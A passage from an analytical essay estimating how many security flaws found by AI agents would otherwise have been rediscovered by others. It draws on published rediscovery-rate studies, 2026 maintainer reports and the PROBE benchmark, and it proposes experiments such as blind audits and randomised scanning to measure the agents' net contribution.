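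Microsoft's and OpenSSL's records of a flaw end when it is fixed. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used data without that limit. Their employer, the RAND Corporation, obtained records of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group that had collected them between 2002 and 2016. The group didn't routinely tell vendors about the flaws, so other people could keep finding them for years.

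In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws the group was holding. Lbath and colleagues cite this figure as 5.7%. The typical rate for a 90-day period was below 1%, and the total over 14 years was 40%.

The same data can support a yearly rate much higher than 5.76%. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone discloses its flaw. If the risk of disclosure were constant, that average would imply a yearly risk of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%. The 5.76% figure is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, while the 13.5% comes from a model fitted to 127 of the exploits. An analyst who uses only the lower rate may therefore overstate an agent's net yield.

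Herr and colleagues assembled the largest collection, with more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in four products, nearly all of high or critical severity. For 12.7% of them, at least two parties reported the flaw before it became public. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL it was about 3.4%, based on two flaws out of 57.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
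|---|---|---|
| Rescorla | Inferred from the pace of discovery | Near 0 to 22% a year |
| Ozment | A second independent report before Microsoft's patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Public disclosure of a privately held flaw | 5.76% in a typical year |
| Herr and colleagues | A report from a second party before the flaw is public | 12.7% |

The studies cover different lengths of time. Herr and colleagues compare their results with RAND's yearly rate, but they could observe each flaw only until it became public, which may have taken weeks. If Chrome's flaws stayed open for 60 days on average and the chance of a second report remained constant, a 10.8% chance in 60 days would amount to about 50% in a year.

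That is probably too high, because more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Second reports may have become rare after that because some flaws are easy to find and the rest are hard, or because maintainers had fixed most of the flaws by then.

The finders also had different aims. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private exploits look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who report flaws publicly. Bounty hunters, by contrast, often examine the same popular products for the same rewards. RAND couldn't count flaws that another group had found and kept secret. This matters when asking whether attackers would have found a flaw, rather than whether a maintainer would have heard of it.

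Ozment lists several reasons why people find the same flaw, such as using similar tools or looking for a newly discovered type of flaw. Android's high rate of duplicates may be an example. The data cover 17 months from July 2015, when Stagefright, a widely publicised flaw, was drawing attention to Android's media code. Several of the duplicates were related to Stagefright.

The way duplicate reports are recorded can also change the estimate. The original version of *Taking Stock* put the rediscovery rate at 15–20%. Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get* explains that the researchers had relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's database, many of which came from Google's automatic testing system. Some of these labels marked repeat reports from a single finder, so the revised paper counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the vulnerability.

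### What a flaw's age reveals

Operators often point out how long people had missed a flaw before an agent found it. Some of AISLE's OpenSSL findings involved problems dating back to 1998. If people have the same chance of finding a flaw each year and miss it for 20 years, the annual chance is probably below 14%, because at 14% they would have only about a 5% chance of missing it that long.

This reasoning is weaker if the analyst picks out a flaw because it is old. A program that started with 100 flaws, each with a 14% chance of discovery per year, would still have about five of them after 20 years. An agent that searches the program today can find only those five, which might be no harder to find than the other 95 were.

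Old flaws are also common because much of the code is old. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They found that 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that time were already in the code when the period began, as were 61% of the lines in the latest version.

Even good evidence that a flaw was unlikely to be found in the past is a poor guide to the future if the searchers change. Suppose people have a 5% chance of finding a flaw in the coming year, and five other groups start running agents that each have a 10% chance. If these searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁵, or 44%.

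The independence assumption is doubtful for groups that use similar models. If an agent has already found the flaw, similar agents probably have more than a 10% chance of finding it too. Ablon and Bogart noted in 2017 that even deeply buried flaws could be rediscovered at a high rate if researchers used the same techniques.

Others quickly got similar tools in 2026. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the already generally available GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. AISLE also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, although a flaw is easier to find after someone else has described it.

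Even without AI, two people can find the same old flaw at almost the same time. Herr and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL for three years when a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Maintainers' accounts from spring 2026 suggest that rediscovery had become more common than the older studies found. Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. Lang and Greg Kroah-Hartman described similar collisions at Red Hat and in the Linux kernel but didn't give a rate.

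If a third of all bugs have more than one finder, someone else also found more than a third of a typical finder's bugs. In the earlier example, 30 of 90 Samba bugs were reported twice, for a total of 120 reports. If each pair of reports came from different finders, 60 of the 120 describe a bug that someone else also reported. On average, Samba would have received reports of half of each finder's bugs without that finder, so the finder's net yield would be half its yield, even over the short time before a fix.

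Bagnall's figure is one maintainer's rough impression of a popular target, so it isn't a rate for software in general. Duplicates from groups using language models, like those at Red Hat, are most relevant to estimating what would happen if one agent disappeared and the others kept running.

### Bugs that maintainers would leave for a decade

The PROBE benchmark suggests a much larger net yield. Paina and colleagues project that more than two-thirds of the valid bugs agents found would remain unfixed for at least ten years at the maintainers' current pace.

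Of every 100 findings, about 85 are valid, and without the agent maintainers would fix an estimated 21 to 27 of those within a decade. The other 58 to 64, or 68–75% of the valid bugs, would remain unfixed. With the stricter figure of 75 valid findings, the unfixed share is 64–72%.

This projection concerns fixes, so it probably overstates net yield. Other people may find a bug that nobody fixes, and more people look for vulnerabilities than for ordinary bugs like PROBE's. The maintainers' pace could also change if they started running agents themselves.

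PROBE doesn't necessarily conflict with the accounts from Samba and the kernel. Its projection assumes that maintainers carry on roughly as they did in 2025 and early 2026, so it is closer to describing a world with few agents. The Samba and kernel maintainers were already receiving reports from many people with similar tools.

### Calculating net yield

If others have the same yearly chance *r* of finding each vulnerability, then after *t* years

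net yield = yield × (1 − *r*)^*t*

The table applies this to an agent with a yield of 100.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Similar to | Net yield after 90 days | After 1 year | After 5 years | Average wait for another finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | RAND's typical year | 98 | 94 | 73 | 16 years |
| 13% | RAND's average lifespan | 97 | 87 | 50 | 7 years |
| 22% | Rescorla's fitted curve | 94 | 78 | 29 | 4 years |
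| 50% | Chrome's rate, if constant over 60-day windows | 84 | 50 | 3 | 17 months |
| 80% | One-third found again within 90 days | 67 | 20 | Fewer than 1 | 7 months |

The rate makes a modest difference after 90 days and a very large one after five years. For AISLE's twelve OpenSSL flaws, the net yield after a year would be about ten at a rate of 13% and about two at 80%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so an estimate should report both yields.

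The last column measures a benefit that net yield leaves out. At a rate of 80%, almost all of the agent's findings would have been found within five years anyway, but the agent brought each discovery forward by about seven months on average. Whether this helped users depends partly on who would have found the flaw next. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 study of Chrome and Firefox, notes that a report is worth more if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the vendor's own experts.

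The formula underestimates net yield over long periods if some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose 50 of the vulnerabilities each have a 44% yearly chance of being found without the agent, and the other 50 have no chance. The average chance is 22%, and the net yield after one year is 78, as in the table. After five years it is about 53 instead of the formula's 29, because the 50 hard ones would still not have been found without the agent.

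### Experiments that would supply the comparison

One option is to plant bugs, as the organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did. According to Aggarwal and Singh, the best systems identified 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86% in the 2025 final, at an average cost of $152 per task.

These results measure how many planted flaws the systems could find. To estimate net yield, the organisers would also need people to search the same code. If an agent found 86 of 100 planted flaws and people found 30, 28 of which the agent also found, the agent's net yield over the contest would be the 58 flaws that people missed. Planting realistic flaws takes skilled work, and the altered code must never reach users.

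Parallel blind audits use real flaws instead. An agent and a human team search the same version of a program without seeing each other's findings, and the organisers count the flaws that only the agent found. This means paying for two searches of the same code, and the result applies only to human teams with similar skill and time. Maintainers can still fix the live version during the audit, as long as the human team works on a frozen copy and doesn't look at the changes.

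An operator could learn more about the outside world from a randomised trial, like the earlier one with 40 modules. Scanning projects in random order avoids leaving any of them unsearched for good. Suppose the operator plans to scan 60 similar projects in a year and draws lots to decide which 30 go first. After six months, the counts might be as follows:

| First finder | 30 projects scanned | 30 projects waiting |
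|---|---|---|
| Agent | 135 | 0 |
| Anyone else | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 150 | 45 |

The agent is credited with 135 vulnerabilities, but only 105 more were found in the scanned projects than in the waiting ones, so its net yield is about 105. The agent reported the other 30 first, but other people would have found them within the six months.

Scanning projects in random order does little harm if the operator can't scan them all at once anyway. The main objection is that an important project may have to wait behind a minor one. Randomizing the order separately within groups of equally important projects would largely solve this, though each comparison would then include fewer projects.

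Staggered access to a new model works in a similar way. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and a company restricting access like this could choose at random which applicants get the model each month. Comparing the fixes made by applicants who have the model with those made by applicants still waiting would show what it adds to the tools they already have. Those still waiting would go without the model's protection, and the comparison would be much less useful once they could buy a similar model elsewhere.

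The most direct experiment would be to withhold a random sample of real findings and count how many of them other people report. It is also the hardest to justify, because attackers could find the same vulnerabilities while users have no fix. If an operator withheld 200 vulnerabilities for 90 days, other people would find about seven of them at a yearly rediscovery rate of 13%, or about 66 at a rate of 80%.

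An operator with a backlog can get similar data without adding to the total delay. Anthropic, for example, could randomize the order in which it reports confirmed bugs of equal severity from its backlog, then count how many someone else reports or fixes while they are still waiting.

A small study of this kind could give only a rough estimate. If others found seven of 200 waiting vulnerabilities within 90 days, the yearly rate could be from about 6% to 25%. That range would rule out a rate like Samba's for those projects, but would include both the rate in RAND's typical year and the rate from Rescorla's fitted curve.
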